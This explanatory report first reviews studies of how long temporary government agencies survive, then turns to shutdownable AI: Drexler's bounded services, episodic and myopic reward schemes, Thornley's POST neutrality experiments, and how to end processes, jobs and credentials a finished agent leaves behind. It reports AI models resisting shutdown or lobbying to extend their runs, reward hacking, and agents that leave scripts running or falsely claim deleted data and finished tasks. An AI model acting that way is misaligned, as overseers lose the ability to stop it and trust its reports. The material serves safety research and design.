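One body ended in year one and one in year three, but the hazard rate was higher in year three because only four bodies were still under observation. Two others were censored, meaning that their outcomes are unknown after year two because they opened just two years before the records stop. The share of bodies ending within four years would appear to be 63 percent if these two were left out and 50 percent if they were treated as survivors. The hazard rates include them only for the two years they were observed. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival (0.9 × 0.67 × 0.75 × 1) gives a 45 percent chance of surviving all four years, so an estimated 55 percent of bodies end within that time.

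Five of the ten bodies ended over a combined 26 body-years, an average of 19 percent a year. The same calculation for Lewis's agencies gives 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, or 3.8 percent a year. That is about twelve times the rate implied by Kaufman's 1923 group. At a steady 3.8 percent a year, half of all new agencies would end within about 18 years.

Lewis then tested whether politics explains which agencies end. He reasoned that opponents who fail to stop an agency's creation can try to abolish it when they win power. Under President Eisenhower, for example, the agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose cotton price forecasts had annoyed some members of Congress.

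The hazard rate was about two-thirds higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was founded. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. It more than tripled when control of both switched from one party to the other. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive set up on its own.

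### Why the risk may rise before it falls

Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that an agency is most at risk of ending when it is new and becomes safer as it gains allies. Theories of agency design suggest the opposite, because the politicians who founded an agency can protect it at first but gradually lose power. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Carpenter and Lewis argued that the risk should start low, rise to a peak and then fall.

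Their model describes a politician who has created an agency without knowing how often it will blunder or defy her. She knows only how the average agency behaves. Evidence reaches her slowly, since newspapers report scandals and hardly ever report competent routine work. She keeps a running score,

*S*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) − *λt*,

where *Z*(*t*) is the total harm the agency has done her by age *t* and *λ* is the harm an average agency does in a year. She closes the agency when *S* first passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing, because closing is nearly impossible to reverse and waiting brings more evidence.

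Suppose the average agency has one damaging failure every two years, and a politician closes any agency whose record is at least two failures worse than average. An agency that fails once a year falls half a failure further behind each year, so it takes four to six years on average to reach the threshold. An agency that fails once every four years moves away from the threshold and will probably never reach it. Few agencies close in the first year because a bad record takes time to build up. The risk of closure then rises as the worst agencies accumulate failures, and falls once most of them have closed, even if no individual agency has become stronger.

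To test the model, Carpenter and Lewis used a corrected version of the earlier data that excluded temporary agencies. This left 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. The hazard rate did rise and then fall, and agencies most commonly ended at about five years. The exact peak is uncertain: the risks in years two and five are too close to tell apart, the smoothed curves peak somewhere between years five and twelve, and the paper's conclusion gives year twelve. The evidence for the early rise is also weaker than the evidence for the later fall. If the risk were the same in years one and five, a difference as large as the measured one would still appear about one time in ten.

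*Explaining the survival of public organizations* (Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) found a similar general pattern among 142 independent federal agencies, meaning agencies outside the cabinet departments. The hazard rate was three to four times as high between ages three and nine as in the first three years, then fell again. The two studies share some agencies, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

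The same curve could arise without slow learning if an agency were safe while its founders held power, vulnerable once they left, and safe again after it found new supporters. Carpenter and Lewis accept this, although they controlled for changes of party. A more direct test of their model would be to check whether agencies close soon after publicised failures, as it predicts, but they left this for later research.

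If politicians do learn this slowly, a review after two years can identify only the worst bodies. This may partly explain why sponsors of US advisory committees renew them so readily.

The model also predicts that governments close fewer agencies when money is short. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay off staff, move programmes and win over the agency's supporters. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. But this result weakened when they controlled for how many new agencies the government was creating, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant. The effect of divided government was more robust. Agencies' hazard rate was over 60 percent higher when one party controlled both branches, presumably because closing an agency then takes less bargaining.

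### Protected agencies and crowded governments

Congress can make an agency harder for the president to control by giving its leaders fixed terms, requiring members from both parties, or letting it bypass the White House budget office. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) found that agencies with these protections last longer. An agency outside normal budget review had an estimated 60 percent chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 20 percent for other agencies. Fixed terms made a smaller difference, with estimates of 35 percent for agencies that had them and 25 percent for those that didn't.

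Lewis argues that protected agencies last longer because they keep producing policies that suit the middle of Congress, whose views change more slowly than the White House's. He assumed this link and did not measure it. Congress may also give the strongest protection to the agencies it most wants to keep, in which case the effect attributed to protection would come from support that already existed. The pattern is less simple for the New Deal bodies. Boin and colleagues found that being outside an existing department increased a body's risk of being abolished at first, and reduced it only after about five and a half years.

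These findings create a difficulty for anyone founding a commission of inquiry, because the independence a commission needs to criticise the government can also make it harder to close.

Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues tested whether crowding affects an agency's risk of ending, an idea that researchers had mostly applied to businesses. Congress may have only so much money and attention for agencies, just as a town can support only so many restaurants. When there were fewer than 66 independent agencies, each additional one was associated with a lower risk for the rest. Above 66, where the number has been since 1973, each additional one was associated with a higher risk, and a 10 percent increase in the number of agencies raised the hazard rate (the rate at which existing agencies end) by 19 percent.

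The turning point is uncertain because the number of agencies never exceeded 75, so the study covers only slightly crowded conditions, and because the estimate behind the upturn is less than twice its standard error. Lewis's 2002 study had also found that agencies were safer in years when their number was growing, though that result concerns growth rather than the total.

The study also found that agencies that changed their missions before relevant legislation were more likely to end, while those that changed them afterwards were less likely to. A widening task therefore does not guarantee survival, even though it was an early sign of permanence at the Financial Action Task Force. The prospect of closure could instead have prompted the early changes, since an agency that expects to close has good reason to look for a new mission.

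### What counts as an ending

The studies disagree about whether some agencies ended. In 1949 the National Archives became the National Archives and Records Service, took on more duties and was placed inside a larger agency. Lewis counted this as a new agency, but van Witteloostuijn and colleagues counted it as the same one because it kept its leader, staff and building.

Neither approach treats a name change alone as an ending. But Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when some of its staff and work continued. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the example of the Council on Economic Policy, which began in 1973 and became part of a new Economic Policy Board a year later. When the government created its drug enforcement agency, four older agencies ended, although the government was doing more of the same work. The 59 percent therefore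 measures how often structures end, and the share of government activities that stopped was much smaller.

Dividing the number of endings by the total years of life makes the studies easier to compare:

| Study | Bodies covered | Ended | Endings per 100 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Departmental organizations of 1923, checked in 1973 | About 15% | 0.3 |
| Lewis | New agencies, 1946–1997 | 251 of 426 | 3.8 |
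| Carpenter and Lewis | Mostly the same, without temporary agencies | 227 of 398 | 3.6 |
| Boin and colleagues | New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 | 47 of 63 | 2.5 |
| Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues | Independent agencies, 1933–2011 | 74 of 142 | 1.5 |

The New Deal bodies have the largest share of endings, partly because the study followed them for more than seventy years, but their yearly rate is lower than that of Lewis's agencies. The rate for independent agencies is low, probably because of the stricter definition of an ending and the inclusion of 20 agencies already established by 1933.

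Even the lower of these rates may be high compared with those of other organizations. Glor (2013) compared studies of how often organizations end in business, government and the non-profit sector. She expected private companies to have the highest rate, but found that the American federal government did. Some of this difference may come from definitions, since governments reorganize often and researchers count many reorganizations as endings.

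None of the samples was designed to cover advisory committees. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, and van Witteloostuijn and colleagues left out commemorative commissions and councils made up of officials from elsewhere. About 4 percent of advisory committees usually close each year, which is close to Lewis's rate for agencies.

A closure rate is also harder to interpret for committees, because many exist without doing anything. Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal endings, reasoning that agencies rarely stop operating while they still legally exist, and that deep budget cuts often lead to a formal ending anyway. This seems reasonable for agencies with staff and budgets, but not for committees such as the inactive health panels that only Congress can close.

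### Do bodies with end dates end sooner?

Three of the studies compare bodies that were meant to be temporary with bodies that were not. Lewis ran his 2002 analysis with and without temporary agencies, and the difference between the results shows that 18 of the 20 temporary agencies had ended by 1997, compared with 233 of the 403 others.

The temporary agencies had about 10.5 endings per 100 years of combined existence, compared with 3.7 for the rest. Because the temporary agencies' rate is based on only 18 endings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 17. At a steady 10.5 percent a year, about half of all temporary agencies would still exist after six years, so one in its sixth year is not unusual. Whether it has outlived its mandate depends on how long its founders gave it.

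Lewis found that temporary agencies had a hazard rate of termination about 3.7 times that of other agencies, after allowing for size, legal origin and political conditions. His broad definition of "temporary" included agencies that the government had created for a war or an economic crisis, even if they had no end date.

Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues looked at whether agencies started with a cut-off date, a specific goal or a fixed budget for their whole life. Agencies that started with one of these had roughly three times the hazard rate of those without.

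The New Deal study found no clear difference between bodies with and without a sunset clause. The 11 with a clause lasted 21.6 years on average, and the other 52 lasted 29.8 years. With so few bodies, this is weak evidence that end dates do nothing. The best estimate is that a clause multiplied the hazard rate by about 1.7, but the margin of error runs from 0.7 to 4, which includes both no effect and the threefold effect in the later study.

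Nearly 22 years is a long average lifespan for bodies that were meant to end, and Boin and colleagues confirm that some outlived their planned end dates. They suggest that a sunset clause might even protect a body from its opponents for a while, much as Gersen argued about temporary laws. Staff who know the end date may also work harder to show that the body is indispensable.

None of these comparisons shows whether bodies closed on time. The 2018 study recorded whether an agency had an end condition when it first appeared in the government's directory, and whether it ever ended. An agency that was due to close after two years but closed after twenty would count as evidence that end conditions work.

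The bodies with end dates also differed from the others from the start. Sponsors tend to set an end date when they expect the job to finish, and such a body might close early even without one. The eight New Deal bodies that provided relief from poverty and unemployment during the Depression lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. The relief agencies closed because the emergency had passed, and Boin and colleagues concluded that sunset clauses had little to do with the difference.

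Texas sets end dates for agencies with continuing work, and few of them close, which also suggests that the kind of work matters more than the date. So some of the threefold difference in risk probably comes from the kinds of work that get end dates, though the studies can't show how much.

A better study would compare bodies with and without end dates that do similar work, such as commissions investigating floods or rail accidents. It would record when each body finished its work, along with any original end date and extensions. A government that keeps a register of its temporary bodies could collect most of this information at little cost.

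## Giving an AI system a goal that ends with its task

People who work for a temporary body may have reasons to keep it going, such as a salary or an unfinished study, even when they know exactly when it will end. An AI system has no salary, but it may also have a reason to continue, because more time would help it achieve most goals. This matters for task-scoped AI systems, which are meant to stop once they finish one bounded task. In some experiments, leading AI models have interfered with attempts to stop them, although clearer instructions largely removed the behaviour in the case that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines most closely. Several researchers have tried to design systems that gain nothing by continuing.

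### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed picturing advanced AI as a collection of services, instead of the usual single agent pursuing one goal across the whole world. Each service does a task for a client, such as translating a book or designing a machine part, within limits on time and cost. Building a new service is itself a bounded task, so even rapid progress in AI would not need a system with open-ended goals.

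Drexler was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts this for goals of indefinite scope and duration. But a translation system's goal is to translate the sentence in front of it, and still running next week would not improve the translation. Any effort the system spent on survival would be wasted, and developers who train it to be efficient would tend to remove that effort. More intelligence does not change this, because a very capable system can work on a small task.

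An AI system can still put unlimited effort into a task that has a clear end. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. Although the game ends, the goal of playing it as well as possible sets no limit on the resources used. A system built for a single task therefore needs a limit on the resources it can use as well as a recognisable finish.

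A collection of services may persist even if each task has a budget and no part of the collection seeks to persist. Drexler concedes this and calls such tendencies "tropisms", like a plant's growth towards light. Software that is useful and doesn't break itself tends to stay in use. He compares the result to an economy, which also grows and acquires resources without a will.

This is a fair reply to anyone who fears a scheming machine, but it helps a sponsor who wants the service to end less. Suppose a ministry runs its flood warnings as a series of one-minute AI tasks. Every task ends on time, yet the service could run for thirty years without anyone deciding that it should. As with the financial firm's ten-week work cycles, setting an end condition for each piece of work does not set one for the whole.

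Users may also want an AI agent to do work that has no natural end, such as earning money for them with as little supervision as possible. Drexler thought that bounded services could meet practical needs at least as well, but a person who has to choose, combine and supervise those services may find one long-running agent more convenient.

In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted the era of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not expected. The same language model can translate a sentence or work on a long project, so the person who sets the task now largely determines whether it has a limit.

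### An agent that can extend its own run

Drexler explains why a bounded goal would not reward self-preservation, but developers still have to produce a system with such a goal. In reinforcement learning, they give a system numerical rewards for good results and adjust it to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The choice of reward affects whether an agent tries to continue, as a small example shows.

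Suppose the invented Flood Commission has an AI agent that sorts one box of documents per step, earns one point for each box, and is due to stop after step 10. It can also spend its first step arranging an extension to 20 steps, but it sorts nothing during that step. If training rewards the ordinary sum of points, stopping on time earns 10 points and extending earns 19. Training therefore favours the extension, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving.

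*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets out the general version of this argument, which comes from work by Turner and colleagues. An agent that shuts down stays shut down, so it loses every later option. Agents that maximise reward tend to avoid such states.

The calculation describes what training favours, but a trained agent may not follow it exactly. Drexler warns against treating reward as something an agent seeks, since it is a signal developers use to shape behaviour. The same caution applies to the remedies, because an agent trained with a well-chosen reward could still learn a different goal.

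One simple change is to discount later points, so that each is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. At a fraction of 0.9, stopping on time is worth 6.5 and extending is worth 7.8, so the agent still extends. At 0.8, stopping is worth 4.5 and extending is worth 3.9, so it stops. But the tenth box is then worth only 13 percent as much as the first, although the commission needs both equally.

Discounting can harm an agent's work in practice. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that discounting made language-model agents take fewer turns on multi-turn tasks and reduced their accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks. A better rule would let the agent be patient during its task and ignore only what comes afterwards.

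### Counting rewards within one episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to draw the line at the end of the task in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They divide the agent's activity into episodes. If an episode has *m* steps, the agent chooses actions to maximise

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ,

the sum of the rewards in the current episode. Rewards in later episodes have no weight at all.

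If steps 11 to 20 belong to a new episode, stopping on time is worth 10 points to the sorting agent and arranging the extension is worth 9, so it has no reason to extend. But if the extension lengthens the current episode, stopping is again worth 10 and extending 19. The proposal therefore works only if the agent cannot add rewarded steps to its current episode.

Cohen and his colleagues also addressed what an agent might do in the outside world during an episode. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Anything the agent gained through the operator's actions outside would come too late to count. They proved that, in the limit, such an agent is indifferent to gaining power in the outside world. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), presents the design as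 an exception to Bostrom's argument.

This is a mathematical result about an algorithm that is too demanding to run, though the authors hope its features can be used in practical systems. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover how the agent behaves while it is still learning. The agent might try to please or mislead the operator to earn more reward, and if it loses points when the operator leaves early, it has a reason to keep the operator in the room. Because the room is sealed, the agent also can't do many useful jobs. It could draft the Flood Commission's report but not telephone witnesses.

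Incentives can also carry over from one episode to the next. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learning method would teach the system that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. The system "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. A short-sighted learning method can hide an incentive that is still present.

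For example, suppose the sorting agent works in one-day episodes and can leave easy boxes for the next day. Leaving them would raise the next day's score, but a training method that uses only the current day's points would not teach the agent to do so. Now suppose the developers train 20 versions of the agent and keep the one that sorts the most boxes in a month. They may select a version that happens to save easy boxes, even though training never rewarded this, because the monthly comparison counts the later gains.

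An agent's good behaviour is weak evidence that an incentive has stayed hidden, because the agent may just lack the ability or experience to pursue it. So Krueger and colleagues built very simple environments, called "unit tests", in which they could be confident that a system would pursue any incentive its training revealed. Failing one of these tests is strong evidence that training revealed the incentive. Passing is weaker evidence that the incentive would stay hidden in a complicated job, where the agent's developers may be making comparisons that the test left out.

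### Leaving the future to an overseer

An agent that ignores the future may do poor work, since many useful steps pay off only later. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", tries to supply foresight from somewhere else. Training treats each step separately and rewards it with

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. What later happens as a result of the action does not affect its reward.

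In the example, sorting a box earns one point immediately. Arranging an extension earns no immediate points, and the nine extra boxes don't enter the calculation directly. The agent therefore learns to arrange an extension only if the overseer's approval is worth more than the point it gives up. An overseer who thinks the commission needs more boxes sorted might give the extension a value of 4. One who thinks ten boxes are enough would give it 0, and the agent would learn to keep sorting.

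MONA is mainly meant to prevent a kind of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. An agent trained on final results can learn a plan whose steps look harmless but whose outcome is bad. Under MONA, the agent gains no reward from steps that are useful only as part of a plan the overseer does not understand. Experiments supported the idea, using language models on two-step tasks and simpler agents on longer tasks in small grid worlds.

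The method assumes that an overseer can judge a step before seeing its results. The agent can still learn to make a single step look better than it is, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem than a hidden plan. The overseer will also not reward useful plans that it fails to recognise.

For a sponsor, the more familiar risk is that an overseer likes the agent's work and approves every extension. US agencies have renewed advisory committees in much the same way. MONA removes the agent's own reason to seek more time, but the overseer still decides when to end the work and may find it easier to let it continue.

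### No preference between long and short runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent that has preferences about how it uses its time but not about how much time it has. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he calls this condition "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent from start to shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

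An agent that valued long and short runs exactly equally might still resist shutdown, because any small improvement to the long run would make the agent prefer it. Thornley wants a lack of preference that survives such improvements. He compares it to someone who chooses at random between pistachio ice cream and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with the chips to mint without. A POST agent goes further, because no improvement, however large, makes it prefer a longer run.

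Given a direct choice between the two lengths, the sorting agent would therefore pick one at random and then sort as many boxes as it could, either 10 or 19. If it chose each length half the time, it would average 14.5 boxes.

An agent meant to accept shutdown would arrange an extension half the time, but Thornley's argument about resisting shutdown mainly concerns uncertain situations, which he expects in real use. Suppose there is already a 50 percent chance that the commission will extend the run to 20 steps, and the agent can spend one step lobbying to raise that chance to 90 percent.

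| | Boxes if the run is short | Boxes if the run is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not lobby | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Lobbies | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An agent that maximises the ordinary sum would lobby. Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST and some other conditions would decline, because lobbying leaves it with one box fewer however long the run turns out to be. He calls this neutrality. Such an agent acts roughly as a person would if they were certain that they could not change the date of their death.

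To train for POST, researchers put the agent through a series of runs in situations it cannot tell apart, and reduce its reward for repeating the same length. The reward for a run is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *c* is the agent's score and *m* is the best possible score for a run of that length. Dividing *c* by *m* gives a perfect short run and a perfect long run the same value. The first part of the formula depends on the number of times the agent has already chosen that length (*n*), the position of the run in the series (*i*), and the number of lengths available (*k*). The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

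When λ is 0.9 and two lengths are available, an agent that has chosen the short run twice gets its third reward multiplied by 0.9 for another short run and by 1.11 for a long one. It cannot remember or observe its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate. Its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and perform well at both.

### What the experiments found

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested this rule on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents based on neural networks and to a language model. Cullen, Garland and colleagues later found that their language-model results were partly due to the order of the answer options. In October 2026 they published new experiments with four models, *Towards shutdownable agents*,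 in which they randomised the order and had the models reason before answering.

In the new results, the neutral coin-collecting agents scored about 0.75 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same run length and 1 means an even split. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also did slightly better in unfamiliar worlds, collecting 74 percent of the best possible score for their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the others. The researchers had not expected this, and they suspect that some randomness kept the agents from adapting too closely to the training worlds.

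The language models answered written questions about imaginary jobs, such as summarising a legal case, by choosing when to shut down and how good the work would be. After training with the rule, they varied much more in how long they chose to run, and still nearly always picked the better work for a given length.

The researchers then tested whether the models would accept a loss to influence their shutdown, although the training had included no such questions. In one question, the model could make a longer run more likely by lowering the quality of its work by two points, however long it ran. Accepting raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model maximising its average score would accept, while a neutral one would decline. The table shows the share of answers that accepted.

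| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new rule | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The rule moved all four models in the intended direction, but on the main test they still gave something up to influence their shutdown in two-thirds or more of their answers. Random answering does not seem to explain the change, because it would pull the shares towards 50 percent, and two models fell below that on the small-gain test. The models also kept making sensible choices on other questions, such as accepting an action that improved the work however long the run lasted. But these were relatively small models answering questions about shutdown, and the researchers have not yet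 tested language-model agents doing real work on a computer.

Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent much less useful. It would choose the ten-step run half the time even if the longer run would let it sort 1,000 boxes. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing the agent only with others that run for the same time, and they acknowledge that this differs from the ordinary meaning. The loss of usefulness matters less for a task-scoped system, because the commission can set a longer run itself if it wants more boxes sorted.

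Thorstad also doubts that a safeguard with such drawbacks is necessary, because an agent with some concern for human preferences should take a request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm. Thornley would like agents to have that concern, but he offers POST as an additional safeguard in case training fails to instil it. In principle, even an agent that cared only about making paperclips would not sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown if it were neutral about how long it ran.

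A neutral agent could still start other agents if they would help it however long it runs. One of the researchers concedes this, but expects that exact copies would also be neutral and that the original would not give up anything to hide them. A sponsor would still have to find them and shut them down.

A neutral agent also has no reason to end its run early when it has finished, and other researchers have tried to give agents one. *Towards shutdownable agents* mentions a 2022 proposal by Dalrymple to give agents goals that make them prefer shutdown after a set period. In 2025, Goldstein and Robinson suggested that an agent could have shutdown as its goal and earn it by doing useful work. The sorting agent would then finish its ten boxes so that it would be shut down, but it might look for a quicker way to make somebody switch it off. Thornley doubts that agents that seek shutdown would be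 very useful.

### What developers tell models about stopping

Developers can also write down how they want a model to respond when somebody tells it to stop. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page draft aims to keep people in control of advanced AI and should guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code bans certain actions and that the company wants feedback on its principles.

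Microsoft's draft code requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The second requirement could matter as much as the first for a system whose goal ends with its task. A model that reaches its time limit with work left to do has a real reason to continue, much like a commission with an unfinished report. If the limit is one of its rules, the model should stop and leave the work unfinished.

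Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models would follow it. Also, the duty to accept shutdown applies only when somebody tries to shut the model down. The Flood Commission would still have to tell its sorting agent that ten steps is a limit, not an estimate, and whether it may ask for more.

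## Ending everything a finished AI agent leaves running

During a task, an AI agent may start other programs, schedule jobs, save notes and receive keys to other systems. Any of these can outlast the agent, even if it stops when it should. Somebody has to go through them one by one, as the FDIC did with the Resolution Trust Corporation's computer systems.

### Small tasks that became permanent

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make several AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. One researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen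 with ten such files, the agent correctly answered that they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the first two scripts running.

In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days. Without being asked, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, much as the lingering Flood Commission took up drought. One of them also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

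The researchers were trying to provoke loops, so these cases don't show how often agents leave things running in ordinary use. The wording of the requests also seems to have mattered. Two of them had no end condition, but in the other a researcher asked an agent to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes.

The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That many tokens cost very little, so a sponsor who relies on a surprising bill to find leftovers like this will miss most of them.

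### What to end, and how to check

| What can remain | What ends it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Stop the whole group of processes, by force if necessary | Look at the operating system's own list of processes |
| Scheduled jobs | Delete the schedule and any rule that restarts the agent | List all jobs under the agent's account, and look again after the next one was due |
| Access credentials | Revoke them, with an expiry time in case nobody does | Try the old credential and confirm that the system refuses it |
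| Stored memory | Archive official records and delete the rest | Search notes, transcripts and backups for a phrase from the task |
| Helper agents | Stop each one and revoke its credentials | Compare a log of what the agent started with what is still running |
| People and programs that depend on the agent | Give notice and name a replacement | Read the access logs, then switch the agent off for a day before removing it |

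Somebody other than the agent should do the checking, because Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task and the state of the computer contradicted it. The tools that control agents can be wrong too. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents. One agent's stop command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Another had no stop command, and the third stopped its task properly. Each result was the same in all five runs, though the companies may have changed their tools since.

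*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a sounder method, in which the agent's software signals a task's whole group of processes to finish, waits five seconds, and then forces any still running to stop. Stopping the whole group matters because a task often consists of a small wrapper program that starts other processes to do the work, and those can keep running if only the wrapper is stopped.

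Rules that automatically restart an agent are easy to forget when shutting it down. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes two ways to schedule an agent. An agent can register its own recurring job, which runs on a fixed timetable indefinitely, or wait for a supervisor program to send it work. The system's designers chose the supervisor for all their agents because agents that scheduled themselves sometimes stopped silently. A supervisor also makes an agent easier to end, since it can stop sending work. However, the operating system restarts any agent that crashes, so whoever closes the agent also has to delete the restart rule.

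It is hard to confirm that an agent's memory has been deleted. Li and colleagues found that deleting an agent's note left the note's text in the session transcript. An agent in *Agents of Chaos* removed researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in its current conversation. Some companies also keep chats that they label as temporary. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) audited 30 AI products and gave examples of companies that keep such chats for 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

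The Flood Commission may have a legal duty to keep some of its agent's notes. It can move those to an archive the agent cannot access and then delete the working copies.

Helper agents need their own entry on the list because they can have as much access as the agent that started them. In all 45 relevant runs by Li and colleagues, a helper could write files outside the project folder if and only if its parent agent could.

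An organization can come to depend on an agent without anybody planning it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, gives an invented example of a purchasing agent whose permissions are checked only once, when the organization starts using it. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, and an attacker who takes over one minor tool can then alter contracts and approve payments. The example is about security, but the same reliance also makes the agent hard to remove, because shutting it down could break programs whose owners didn't know they depended on it. Switching the agent off for a trial day would reveal those programs while somebody can still switch it back on.

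### How a lease works

A checklist doesn't help if everybody forgets to use it. Access can still end if it is granted as a lease, which lapses after a fixed time unless someone renews it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea for computers that share files.

Workstations at the time often kept local copies of files from a central server, because asking the server every time was slow. The server then had to make sure that nobody used an old copy after a file changed. It could ask every workstation for approval before changing the file, but a workstation that had crashed would never answer. Under a lease, the server promises not to change the file without the workstation's approval, but only for a fixed term. Gray and Cheriton's example uses a term of ten seconds:

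1. A workstation opens a program and receives a ten-second lease on the program's file.
2. Five seconds later it needs the file again and uses its own copy without asking the server.
3. After ten seconds it has to check with the server and extend the lease before using the copy again.
4. If somebody installs a new version during the lease, the server asks the workstation to approve the change. If the workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change.

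The permission ends if nobody acts, so a failure can delay the change by at most ten seconds. The server doesn't need to detect whether the workstation has crashed or lost its connection.

A shorter lease reduces this delay but requires more messages. If *N* workstations each read a file *R* times a second and a lease lasts *t* seconds, the server handles

2*NR* / (1 + *Rt*)

renewal messages a second. Gray and Cheriton measured about 0.864 reads a second on their own system. A ten-second lease therefore cut these messages to 1/(1 + 8.64), or about 10 percent, of the number needed to check every time. Much longer leases would have gained little, because the server's total load was already within 5 percent of what it would have been if leases never ended. Permanent permission saved hardly any work compared with a lease of ten seconds.

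An access credential that expires applies the same principle to an agent. The original scheme relied on workstations to obey their leases, and a workstation with a slow clock could keep using a lease after it had expired on the server. The system that receives a credential should check the time itself and refuse the credential if it has expired, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation or clock.

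### One credential and three endings

Suppose the Flood Commission's agent needs access to the environment ministry's archive to sort its documents. At 9:00 the archive gives it a credential that lasts one hour.

Normally, the agent sorts the last box at 9:40 and the commission's supervisor program then revokes the credential. If the supervisor program fails to do this, the credential expires at 10:00, and the agent has 20 minutes of access it did not need.

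If the agent crashes at 9:25, it can't clean up after itself, but the credential still expires at 10:00. A crash at a random moment would leave half an hour of unneeded access on average. If the operating system restarts the agent, the new copy will request a new credential and should receive one only if the task is still open.

In the third case, the agent's developers reasonably want to stop jobs from failing when a credential expires, so they add a script that requests a new one for the agent every 50 minutes. The agent finishes at 9:40, but nobody stops the script, and at 9:50 it obtains another hour of access. After 30 days it has obtained 864 credentials for a task that took 40 minutes. An auditor who looks for old credentials will find nothing wrong, because none is ever more than an hour old.

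Letting the agent renew its own access removes the protection, because access then continues unless somebody acts. An agency that renews its own advisory committee creates the same weakness, but it must at least file paperwork. Gray and Cheriton noticed a mild version of this problem. A workstation that extends its leases early gets faster access to files, but keeps requesting extensions when it is idle.

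The power to renew credentials should belong to a person or program that can check whether the task is open and gains nothing from continuing it. The commission could give that power to its supervisor program, which would renew credentials only for tasks that a register lists as open. A named official would set a limit, such as eight hours, that the program could not exceed. Asking the official to approve each hour would probably be less safe, because people who see the same request eight times a day soon stop reading it.

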